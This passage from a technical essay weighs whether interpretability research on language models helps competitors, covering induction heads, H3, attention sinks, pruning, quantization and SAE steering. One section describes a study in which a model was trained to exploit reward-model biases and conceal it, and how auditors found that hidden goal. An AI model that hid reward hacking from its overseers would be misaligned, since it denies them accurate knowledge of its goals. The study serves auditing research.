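| Lindsey and colleagues | March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 5 months |
| Lindsey | October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | nearly 3 months |
| Gurnee and colleagues | July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 5 months |

Lindsey ran his experiments before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, so his paper did not cover the newest Claude models when it appeared. A few people see results before publication. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they discussed the workspace study with Lindsey from late May, more than a month before it was published. Opus 4.6 was already public by then.

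All three studies used some models that Anthropic never released. Lindsey tested versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests, and some of the older ones did better than the public versions, which were reluctant to take part. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished Claude model with its base model. They also examined experimental models with deliberately implanted faults, as did Lindsey and colleagues. A rival learns that such versions exist and a little about how training changes them. None of the studies describes a new generation of Claude before its release.

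The studies also show what Anthropic can inspect. In March 2025 it could draw attribution graphs for a lightweight model, and by July 2026 it was reading and changing the internal states of Opus models. This is a smaller advance than the move to larger models suggests, because any developer can record the activations of a model it runs. The lens needs one matrix per layer and a thousand prompts, whereas the attribution graphs in the Haiku study needed a transcoder with 30 million features. The lens results therefore don't show whether Anthropic can draw useful attribution graphs for its largest models.

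Competitors can also learn the tools' limits. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important computations in a safety audit. A rival state deciding how much to trust Anthropic's assurances about a model might find this warning more useful than the explanation of how Haiku adds numbers.

### Whether outputs had already shown these abilities

None of the studies revealed an ability that would obviously change a competitor's plans. Publishing how a model answers two-step factual questions, writes rhymes and does sums seems to reveal little, because customers can already see these abilities. Findings on silent arithmetic and the detection of planted concepts may reveal more, because ordinary use doesn't show them. However, the silent arithmetic involved easy sums that the model can do openly, and the model detects planted concepts only about one time in five.

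The published cases, however, are a biased sample because Anthropic chose what to study and what to release. If its researchers had found a valuable hidden ability, they might not have published it. The lack of published examples of such abilities is therefore better evidence of what developers have shared than of what interpretability can find.

The argument could be tested on models trained to have hidden goals. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. They then tested whether teams with and without access to the model's internals could discover the goal. Lindsey and colleagues later found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 dialogues they tried, but in only one of 100 controls without the dialogue format. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias"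 in the lens output on harmless questions such as what 17 times 23 is, and never in a model without the hidden goal. In the Lindsey and Gurnee studies, though, the researchers already knew what to look for.

In a similar contest, teams could search for abilities instead of goals. One team would have only the public interface, and the other could also examine the activations. If the second team found a useful ability that the first had missed despite careful prompting, and then got the model to display it, that would count against the argument. An early sign would be finding correct answers in the activations of a model that gives wrong ones. For example, Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to identify a protein's function from its raw sequence, and a further test could show whether the model can also name the function when asked.

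If a developer published a case study before releasing the model, even an account of ordinary arithmetic or planning would tell competitors about abilities they couldn't yet test.

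## Interpretability findings that shaped later model designs

A published finding can help competitors long after it appears, including with models that its discoverers never studied. To check whether it has, one can look for three grades of influence. The weakest is citation, in which a later paper on model design refers to the finding. Credit is stronger, in which the designers state that the finding led them to the design. The strongest is adoption, in which a widely used model includes the design.

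Even when a later model uses a design suggested by an interpretability finding, engineers might have reached that design without the finding. And if the researchers behind the finding were trying to make models cheaper to run, safety researchers could not have prevented the gain by keeping their own work private.

### Induction heads

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

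An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Ms Verrall" and later reaches "Ms" again, the head makes "Verrall" more likely to come next. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains that this takes two heads. One in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Verrall" records that it followed "Ms". When "Ms" appears again, the induction head attends mostly to "Verrall" and raises its logit.

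Olsson and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads do much more than copy. Even in large models, they argued, these heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. A later experiment supports this for one artificial task, learning to predict made-up sequences. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the induction heads in three models. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion also got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

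### From a finding to a test for new architectures

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model (SSM) avoids this by carrying a state of fixed size from token to token. For an input *u* and a state *x*, it computes

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i.$$

In 2022, state space models (SSMs) needed less compute than attention on long texts but were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tasks to investigate why. In the induction head task, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it has to remember several pairs, so after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2. They cited Olsson and colleagues as evidence that the abilities these tasks test account for most in-context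 learning.

Existing SSMs did poorly on both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models had trouble recalling what came after a particular event and comparing distant tokens, so they designed a layer called H3 to do both. The table compares H3 with two older SSMs, S4D and Gated State Spaces. The first two rows give accuracy for two-layer models, and the last gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for models with about 125 million parameters.

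| Test | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head task | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Perplexity on web text | 24.9 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 |

An H3 layer contains two SSMs and two multiplications:

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\bigl(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V\bigr).$$

Part of the layer can handle the pair "a 2" as follows. The shift SSM stores the previous token, so it outputs "a" when the current token is "2". The inner multiplication lets "2" through because "a" came before it. The diagonal SSM stores the "2" and keeps outputting it. The outer multiplication blocks this output until the current token is "a" again, when the layer outputs "2".

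The best model was a hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest. It reached a perplexity of 19.6, one point better than the transformer. A larger hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of the same size.

H3 qualifies for the grade of credit because Fu and colleagues state that they built the layer to solve these tasks. It is less clear how much they needed the finding. The associative recall task comes from a 2016 paper, six years before the work on induction heads, and they describe the layer as "loosely inspired by linear attention", an older form of attention that needs less computation. A hybrid of Gated State Spaces with two attention layers also reached 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid, so most of the H3 hybrid's advantage over earlier SSMs came from keeping some attention. The pure H3 model's three-point lead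 over Gated State Spaces is better evidence that the diagnosis helped.

The research on induction heads came from Anthropic, which treats interpretability largely as safety research, while Fu and colleagues wanted better and faster models. H3 is therefore a reasonable example of a capability externality, although researchers could have found the same weakness using the 2016 task alone.

### Hyena, Mamba and the hybrids of 2026

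The 2023 paper on Hyena, an architecture that uses long convolutions in place of attention, also credits Olsson and colleagues. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, Hyena's acknowledgements state that the work "would not have been possible without" several kinds of help, including research on the mechanisms of transformers. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, so this is weaker evidence than an account of how the finding led to a particular part of the design. Fu, Dao and Christopher Ré worked on both H3 and Hyena, according to the reference list of *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in such models.

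Dao and Albert Gu then developed Mamba, a widely cited SSM. Fu and colleagues had thanked Gu for discussing H3's architecture. The idea could have reached Mamba through these personal links, but they don't show how much difference it made. Mamba's successor, Mamba2, led to Gated DeltaNet. The original Gated DeltaNet paper, which *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Improving Mamba2 with delta rule".

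In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet to mix information between tokens and the fourth uses ordinary attention, according to *dQwen3.5* (2026), which describes such hybrids as a growing class. The Qwen Team kept this ratio in a later model, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares the hybrid with two alternatives. The team trained three models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 480 billion tokens each. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.81 over nine benchmarks, compared with 51.15 for a hybrid that used sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens, and 49.87 for full attention in every layer. The team points out that the comparison does not isolate which component caused each improvement.

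Other leading developers have made different choices. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a transformer that saves computation by compressing what attention reads. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) alternates 128-token sliding-window attention with full attention. Hybrids with recurrent layers are widely used but have not replaced attention.

Gated DeltaNet has a strong built-in capacity for associative recall. Each head stores values under keys in a matrix *S*, and updates it at every token:

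$$e_t = v_t - (\alpha_t S_{t-1})^{\top} k_t, \qquad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t e_t^{\top}.$$

The factor α lets old content fade. The error *e* is the gap between the new value and what the matrix already holds under that key, and β sets how much of the gap to correct. If the matrix holds 2 under a key of length 1 and the new value is 5, then with no fading and β = 0.9 the stored value becomes 4.7.

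The Qwen Team traces the idea of storing pairs in a matrix to research on "fast weights", weights that change as a network reads, so the idea may not be a direct result of H3's test tasks. The 2016 paper that Fu and colleagues cite for associative recall is also about fast weights. Engineers interested in recurrent memory thus had a reason to work on recall long before anyone described induction heads. Hybrids have been adopted, but the evidence that induction heads led to the Qwen designs is indirect.

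### Why the first few tokens matter

In the summer of 2023, Guangxuan Xiao, an intern at Meta, was trying to make a chatbot handle conversations longer than its training texts. A transformer normally stores the key and value of every token it has read in a KV cache, which grows with the conversation. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits the cache's size, but Xiao recalls in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* that the models began to produce nonsense as soon as the first few tokens were gone.

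Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found the cause by looking at where the heads directed their attention. In most layers, a large share went to the first tokens, whatever those tokens were. The researchers named such tokens attention sinks. Their explanation starts from the softmax function, which turns a head's scores *a* into weights:

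$$w_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{a_l}}.$$

An attention head's weights have to add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. If the first token has a score of 5 and three others have a score of 0, the first gets 98% of the attention and the others get less than 1% each. If the first token's value is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the model's computation, which is useful when none of the tokens are relevant. Deleting the first token raises each of the others to 33%, and the head then adds a lot of irrelevant information.

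Xiangming Gu and colleagues later supported this explanation in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). When they replaced softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to 1, no sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

StreamingLLM fixes this by permanently keeping the first four tokens in the cache, along with a window of recent ones. The cache then stays at a fixed size, such as 1,024 tokens, however long the conversation gets. The table shows perplexity for caches of the same size with and without the first four tokens.

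| Model | Cache size (tokens) | Recent tokens only | First four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1,024 | 5,158 | 5.40 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 3,360 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 2,048 | 460 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 2,048 | 21.6 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 2,048 | 17.9 | 12.12 |

The failure was catastrophic for Llama 2 and much milder for Falcon and Pythia. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, Llama-2-13B still had a perplexity of 5.60, so the tokens' position matters more than their meaning. Models from all four families stayed stable over 4 million tokens when the sinks were kept. The method ran up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputing the window for each new token. It does not extend a model's memory, because the model still loses everything between the first four tokens and the recent window.

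### Sinks in released models

Xiao and colleagues also suggested building a sink into a model from the start. They trained models with 160 million parameters and found that one with a special sink token needed to keep only that token, while an ordinary model needed several. They also tested a formula proposed by Evan Miller, which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that the weights can add up to less than 1. This helped less, because the model still needed other initial tokens.

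In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models with a similar feature. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number *s* for each attention head, which enters the softmax as

$$w_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_{l} e^{a_l}}.$$

If *s* is 5 and the three real tokens each have a score of 0, each token gets less than 1% of the attention and the rest goes to no token. Setting *s* to 0 gives Miller's formula, because *e*⁰ is 1. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the feature adds only 2,304 numbers, one per head, to nearly 117 billion parameters.

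OpenAI clearly adopted the design, but how much credit the sink research deserves is debatable. Xiao writes that OpenAI's card explicitly attributes the design to his work. The card describes it as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks". Off-by-one attention is Miller's proposal, and the card does not state which idea OpenAI considered first. Its architecture description also gives no measurement of how much the feature helped.

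Later developers disagree about its value. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, credits the design to gpt-oss, an American developer's open-weight release. It reports that the design "dramatically" improved models that combine sliding windows with full attention, which then matched or beat models with full attention throughout. But *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), from another Chinese developer, reports no clear or consistent improvement from testing the same feature. The first token still acted as a sink in several heads, and MiniMax left the feature out.

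*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) offers a possible reason for the remaining sinks. OpenAI's learned number absorbs attention but has no value vector, so a head can't use it to add a constant to its output. The researchers suspect that gpt-oss still uses the first token for that purpose.

### A gate that removed the sink

Alibaba's Qwen researchers reached a related design by starting from gates. Gates are small functions that control how much of a signal passes through a network, and researchers have used them since the 1990s. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each attention head's output *Y* by a gate that depends on the current token's vector *X*:

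$$Y' = Y \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(XW).$$

The sigmoid gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, so a head whose gate is near 0 can contribute almost nothing without sending its attention to a sink. The researchers compared many versions of the gate on a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Version | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
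| No gate | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for every number in a head's output | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3% |
| Gates shared by all heads | 5.801 | 60.06 | 30.1% |
| Gates limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1% |

Adding more experts used twice as many extra parameters as the best gate but reduced perplexity only to 5.964. Gates also made training more stable. In one test on a smaller model, training at a high learning rate failed without gates but worked with them. Gates improved performance less in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, lowering perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 and raising the MMLU score by half a point.

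The version with shared gates got about 85% of the best version's improvement in perplexity while still sending 30% of its attention to the first token, so removing the attention sink does not explain most of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the extra nonlinear step that a gate adds between two matrix multiplications.

The sink may matter more for long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens without further training. Before the extension, the models with and without gates scored about equally at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a test of long-context ability (79.77 and 79.50). After it, at 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated model 31.65. The researchers suggest that sinks adapt badly to the extension, but do not claim to have shown this rigorously.

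Released models also use this design. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* describes gated attention in Qwen3-Next as a response to sinks, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5's full-attention layers have the same gate. The researchers themselves describe a smaller role for sinks, since they studied gates first and then found that the sink had disappeared. They also cite Olsson and colleagues, but this shows only the weakest grade of influence because the citation supports just the general point that different heads do different jobs.

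Xiao was solving an engineering problem and the Qwen team wanted better models, so neither line of work began with safety. Engineers would probably have found the sink soon without StreamingLLM. Xiao notes that researchers had already seen BERT direct surprising amounts of attention to punctuation and separator tokens, and others found something similar in image models the same summer. Miller's formula came from work on a different problem, extreme values that make models hard to compress. The sink research did show why short caches failed, and software companies adopted StreamingLLM within months. By Xiao's account, Intel added it to its tools in October 2023, Hugging Face in December and NVIDIA in January 2024. Attention sinks are good evidence that examining a model's internals can improve later models, but the improvement was not a capability externality, because it was the purpose of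 the research.

### Retrieval heads

Some attention heads fetch particular details from anywhere in a long text, while others mostly use the sink and recent tokens. *DuoAttention* (2024) applies this difference to memory. The first kind, retrieval heads, keep the keys and values of the whole text. The others, streaming heads, can manage with a small cache like StreamingLLM's. If a fraction *r* of the heads are retrieval heads, the streaming heads keep *w* tokens each, and the text has *T* tokens, the cache shrinks to

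$$r + (1 - r)\frac{w}{T}$$

of its full size. For a text of 100,000 tokens and a small cache of 1,024, a model with half retrieval heads would need 51% of the usual memory, and one with a quarter would need 26%. The saving can never exceed a factor of 1/*r*, however long the text.

The purpose was again efficiency. The finding seems necessary for this method, because shortening a retrieval head's cache would delete details the model might need. But the broader idea of giving only part of a model access to the whole text doesn't seem to depend on the finding. In gpt-oss, layers with full attention alternate with layers limited to 128 tokens, and OpenAI traces this pattern in its card to GPT-3, which is several years older than DuoAttention. The Qwen Team keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers because a fixed-size state can't easily reproduce exact details from earlier in a text. Both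 developers divide the work between layers before training, whereas DuoAttention sorts the heads of an existing model. The resemblance is not good evidence that the finding about retrieval heads influenced these designs, so this case reaches the grade of credit but not clearly that of adoption.

### The publication lesson drawn from H3

H3 caused some alarm among AI safety researchers. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented it as a real example of interpretability speeding up AI development, a risk its author had thought mostly theoretical. The post did not predict much damage from H3 or Hyena, and called this type of architecture unlikely to become the state of the art. But it concluded that capability externalities are a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. It suggested sharing results privately and learning from how military researchers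 exchange work without making it public. The author also recognised that publishing drives scientific progress, and was unsure whether it was worth the risk.

One commenter replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. Other designers had credited interpretability for their designs before, but as far as the commenter knew, none of those designs had led to a real advance, especially not one that lasted as models grew. Another commenter wrote that papers using interpretability to improve capabilities all seemed to rely on Anthropic's research on transformer circuits.

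Later events are evidence against parts of both the post and the replies. Recurrent hybrids are now the main design in Qwen's models, though with Gated DeltaNet layers instead of H3's. Learned sinks and gates are also still used in models far larger than those in the original experiments, and neither came from Anthropic's research. If safety researchers had shared their findings only through a private channel, Fu and colleagues might not have seen the induction head paper, and H3 might have been delayed. OpenAI and Xiaomi would still have learned about attention sinks, because engineers found them while trying to make chatbots run longer.

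## Tests of whether interpretability makes models cheaper or better

The histories of H3 and attention sinks don't show whether engineers would have reached the same designs without looking inside a model. Researchers can get closer to an answer by compressing or training the same model in two ways, one that uses interpretability and one that doesn't, and comparing the results. The ordinary method needs to be a good one, because beating a crude alternative doesn't show that interpretability adds anything to what engineers already do.

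### Removing weights and attention heads

Pruning shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. The simplest rule removes the smallest weights. Wanda, a common method, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its inputs and removes the weights with the lowest products. Neither rule requires knowing what a weight does.

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, tried to supply that missing information. They switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much the model's error rose on reasoning questions:

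$$\Delta(h) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\text{model without } h) - \mathcal{L}(\text{model})\bigr].$$

They rescaled these scores to a factor *I*(*h*) between 1 and 10, multiplied the size of each weight by the factor for its head, and removed the weights with the lowest products. A weight of 0.2 in the most important head has a product of 2, while a weight of 0.5 in the least important head has a product of 0.5 and is removed first. MLP weights don't belong to a head, so they get the average factor of the heads in their layer, which is a crude estimate.

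The table gives accuracy in percent, with Wanda's score first and the guided method's second. GSM8K has school maths problems, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, and ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and weights removed | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, 10% | 59.5 / 71.5 | 65.0 / 65.5 | 68.7 / 74.2 |
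| Llama-3-8B, 20% | 72.1 / 65.4 | 60.5 / 63.1 | 43.9 / 70.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, 50% | 1.7 / 0.5 | 51.7 / 6.9 | 8.5 / 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B, none | 42.9 | 64.3 | 55.2 |
| Mistral-7B, 10% | 46.4 / 45.7 | 65.1 / 65.3 | 34.0 / 34.2 |
| Mistral-7B, 20% | 43.6 / 44.4 | 63.8 / 64.8 | 34.9 / 33.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 50% | 11.5 / 27.3 | 49.5 / 53.0 | 44.7 / 52.6 |

The guided method wins more often than it loses, but some of the results are strange. With Wanda, Llama 3 did better at maths after losing 20% of its weights than after losing 10%. With either method, Mistral did better at science after losing 50% of its weights than after losing 10%. Guessing on yes-or-no questions should give a score of about 50%, so a score of 6.9% suggests that Llama 3 had mostly stopped answering in the required format. The scoring used only the last line of each answer, so part of the guided method's advantage, including the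 jump from 43.9% to 70.8%, may reflect how the model formatted its answers.

Sheth and colleagues did not compare their method with SparseGPT, which needs more computation because it adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones. Their method seemed to do worse than Wanda in exploratory tests on a mixture-of-experts model, but they give no figures for those tests. Also, zeros scattered through a matrix save little time on most current hardware.

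Removing whole heads does save time. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed heads from four models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using the same kind of score to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K halved after the loss of only 12% to 15% of the heads. Choosing the same number of heads by the size of their weights was far worse, and reduced one of the smaller models from 63% accuracy to about 1%. So the scores contain information that weight size lacks, but few developers would accept losing half a model's accuracy to remove an eighth of its heads.

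The scores also depend heavily on whether they measure each head's contribution to the final answer or to the written reasoning. A reasoning model has usually stated the answer in its reasoning already, and repeating it is so easy that nearly every head looks unimportant when only the final answer is scored. In the two smaller models, pruning by final-answer scores gave accuracy 28 and 32 percentage points lower than pruning by reasoning scores. In the two larger models, accuracy was 20.5 points lower and 1.1 points higher, but these differences varied too much over three runs to be conclusive.

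Mishra's finer-scale results are discouraging for anyone hoping to prune a model by understanding its parts. Removing a single MLP neuron had a smaller effect than numerical noise, and measurements became repeatable only for groups of about 100 neurons. Protecting the components that seemed specific to reasoning worked worse than protecting those that mattered in general.

SAE features do not provide an obvious pruning rule. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that the pruning method Wanda preserves up to 3.7 times as many features as removing the smallest weights does. But the features that disappeared had as much influence on the model's output as those that survived, so a developer can't judge a pruned model by counting its surviving features.

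Pruning can also help interpretability. To make circuits easier to find, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, used causal tests to decide which attention heads to keep for a task. They report better pruned models than traditional methods produce. Pruning a model before running a standard circuit search sped up the search by about 60% to 93%.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few values. Developers can usually go from 16 bits per weight to 4 without much harm, but 2 or 3 bits often damage a model badly. If developers can identify a small number of sensitive weights, keeping those at full precision reduces the damage.

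Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, adapted a technique for finding circuits. In the original technique, researchers run a model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, and use the differences in activations to estimate which of them matter. Xiao and colleagues compared the normal model with a crudely rounded copy instead, and scored each weight by

$$|W|\cdot\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}\right|\cdot|W_{\text{rounded}} - W|.$$

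The formula's last factor is how far rounding moves the weight, and the middle one is how sensitive the model's error is to that movement. Their product estimates the damage. If rounding moves one weight by 0.1 and another by 0.02, but the error is ten times as sensitive to the second, the estimated damage is twice as large for the second. The first factor gives extra protection to large weights. The researchers typically kept about 0.35% of weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest.

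The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at about 2 bits per weight. GPTQ is a standard rounding method, and SliM-LLM was the strongest competitor. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Method | Average bits | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 16 | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| GPTQ | 2.00 | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| SliM-LLM | 2.125 | 20.1% | 34.8% |
| Task-Circuit Quantization | 2.10 | 36.1% | 49.2% |

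Across all tasks, the average gain over SliM-LLM at 2 bits was 14.7 percentage points. Most of these tests used examples of the task to choose the weights. With general text instead, the gain on the humanities part of MMLU was 7.2 points.

This is the best evidence that an idea from interpretability can make models cheaper to run. But the gain is largest at 2 bits, where the compressed model is least useful because it has lost half its ability at maths. At 3.1 bits, the method keeps 96% of the original MMLU score, roughly two points more than SliM-LLM. The main results are for an 8-billion-parameter model, with further experiments at 32 billion.

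How much credit interpretability deserves is also debatable. Since at least 1990, engineers have used derivatives of a network's error to decide which weights to remove, according to the history of pruning in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). Xiao and colleagues took their formula from circuit discovery, but someone could have derived it without knowing about circuits. The method also doesn't show what the protected weights do.

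### Passing on reasoning through an SAE

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, which can be very expensive. The model attempts many problems, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. *Resa* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar improvement in reasoning for about a dollar.

They started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had already trained on the outputs of its larger reasoning model, R1. The procedure has two stages:

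1. The researchers train an SAE on the activations of a source model at one layer. The training text consists of questions and verified answers, without any worked steps.
2. They freeze the SAE and insert it into a target model, so that later layers receive its reconstruction instead of the original activation. They then train small adapters in the target to minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde y, y)$, the gap between the model's predictions with the SAE, $\tilde y$, and without it, $y$.

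They then remove the SAE and keep the adapters. In the cheapest version, the source and target are the same model. The table gives average scores on six maths and science tests.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's model, unchanged | 41.18% |
| Ordinary finetuning on the same questions and answers | 39.00% |
| SAE method with a ready-made SAE | 44.99% |
| SAE method with a new SAE, same source and target | 48.06% |
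| Reinforcement learning | 48.16% |

Training took about 20 minutes on two GPUs. Wang and colleagues put the saving over RL at more than 2,000 times in cost.

The comparison with ordinary finetuning is less convincing than it looks, because the training examples put only the final answer where the model would normally write its reasoning. Finetuning on them probably taught the model to skip its reasoning, which would explain why it scored lower than before. A better control would keep the adapters and the training objective but replace the SAE with a random dictionary. If that worked equally well, the gain would not depend on the SAE's features.

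The tests are also small. Two of the six have only 30 questions each, so one answer changes the score by 3.33 points. When the researchers applied the method to each of 26 layers in turn, the average score ranged from 45.5% to 49.4%. The gain of nearly seven points over the starting model is larger than this range, but the small differences between versions of the method mean little.

Some evidence suggests that the method does not depend on understanding the features. Wang and colleagues looked for "reasoning features", meaning features that fire only at the markers where the model's reasoning begins and ends. The layer that gave the best result had none of these, and the layer with the most, five, scored 1.8 points lower. They argue that reasoning features and high scores cluster in similar parts of the network, but with 26 layers and at most five such features in any of them, this pattern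 could easily be due to chance.

### What a reasoning model adds to its base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked what reasoning training changes. They steered each base model at chosen moments to try to make it perform like the reasoning model trained from it.

The researchers first trained a very small SAE, with 5 to 15 features, on the average activation of each sentence in the reasoning model's answers. The features corresponded to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. With so few features, five SAEs trained from different random seeds shared 93% of their features, far more than the much larger SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared. For each kind of step, they then trained a steering vector for the base model.

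The combined system generates text with the base model and steers it only where the reasoning model would choose a different next token. At those points, the SAE identifies the kind of step the reasoning model is taking, and the system adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, and the share of the gap between the base and reasoning models that steering closed. The first three reasoning models were trained with RL, the fourth was trained on R1's written answers, and QwQ-32B had both kinds of training.

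| Reasoning model | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three maths tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four RL models. The paper reports 11% for models distilled from R1, but its published figures average 8% for the four distilled models and 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. Steering was less effective on the two harder tests, where it closed only about half the gap for the two larger RL models.

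The vectors themselves matter. Replacing them with random ones of the same length made the base model do worse than with no steering at all. Choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap in the two models tested. The system steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens for the RL models, so the vectors could do little to determine the answer.

Steering does not reduce the compute needed for reasoning, though, because the reasoning model has to run the whole time, and using that model alone would give better answers. The value of the work is in its explanation of what training does. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas training on another model's reasoning adds new ones. A developer who believed this might spend less on RL. But the same paper cites work in which tiny adapters recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning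 performance, so a developer could exploit the idea without an SAE.

If the second half of the conclusion is right, distillation through public interfaces may help a rival more than its own RL, since it could add abilities that the rival's base model lacks. The researchers concede that their vectors may instead be poor at capturing what distilled models learn.

### Choosing training data and controlling behaviour

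SAE features might also help developers choose training data. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses them to select examples for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. For example, if one example activates features 1, 2 and 3, a second activates 1 and 2, and a third activates only 4, a developer with room for two could pick the first and third, which together cover all four features. This method is worth using only if its selections work better than a random sample of the same size and better than selections made by simpler ways of finding varied examples. Instability in large SAEs' feature lists also makes the selections unstable.

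Other uses aim at control, meaning that the model does what its developer wants, and some results are positive. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) cites one study that used SAE features to find and remove bias in a classifier. In another study it cites, switching off features was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, when labelled examples were scarce. A rival could use such techniques to make a product more reliable, or to make a model follow a government's line more closely, but neither use would make the model more capable.

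Larger comparisons have favoured ordinary methods. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation by Wu and others, who tried to make a model include a given concept in its answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt and finetuning the model both worked better than amplifying an SAE feature. SAE features also did worse than other methods at making a model forget knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

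### Detecting concepts with and without an SAE

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a particularly careful test of whether SAEs help with the practical task of training probes. A probe can take SAE features as input instead of raw activations. Because each feature is supposed to represent one concept, this should help most when training examples are few or unreliable.

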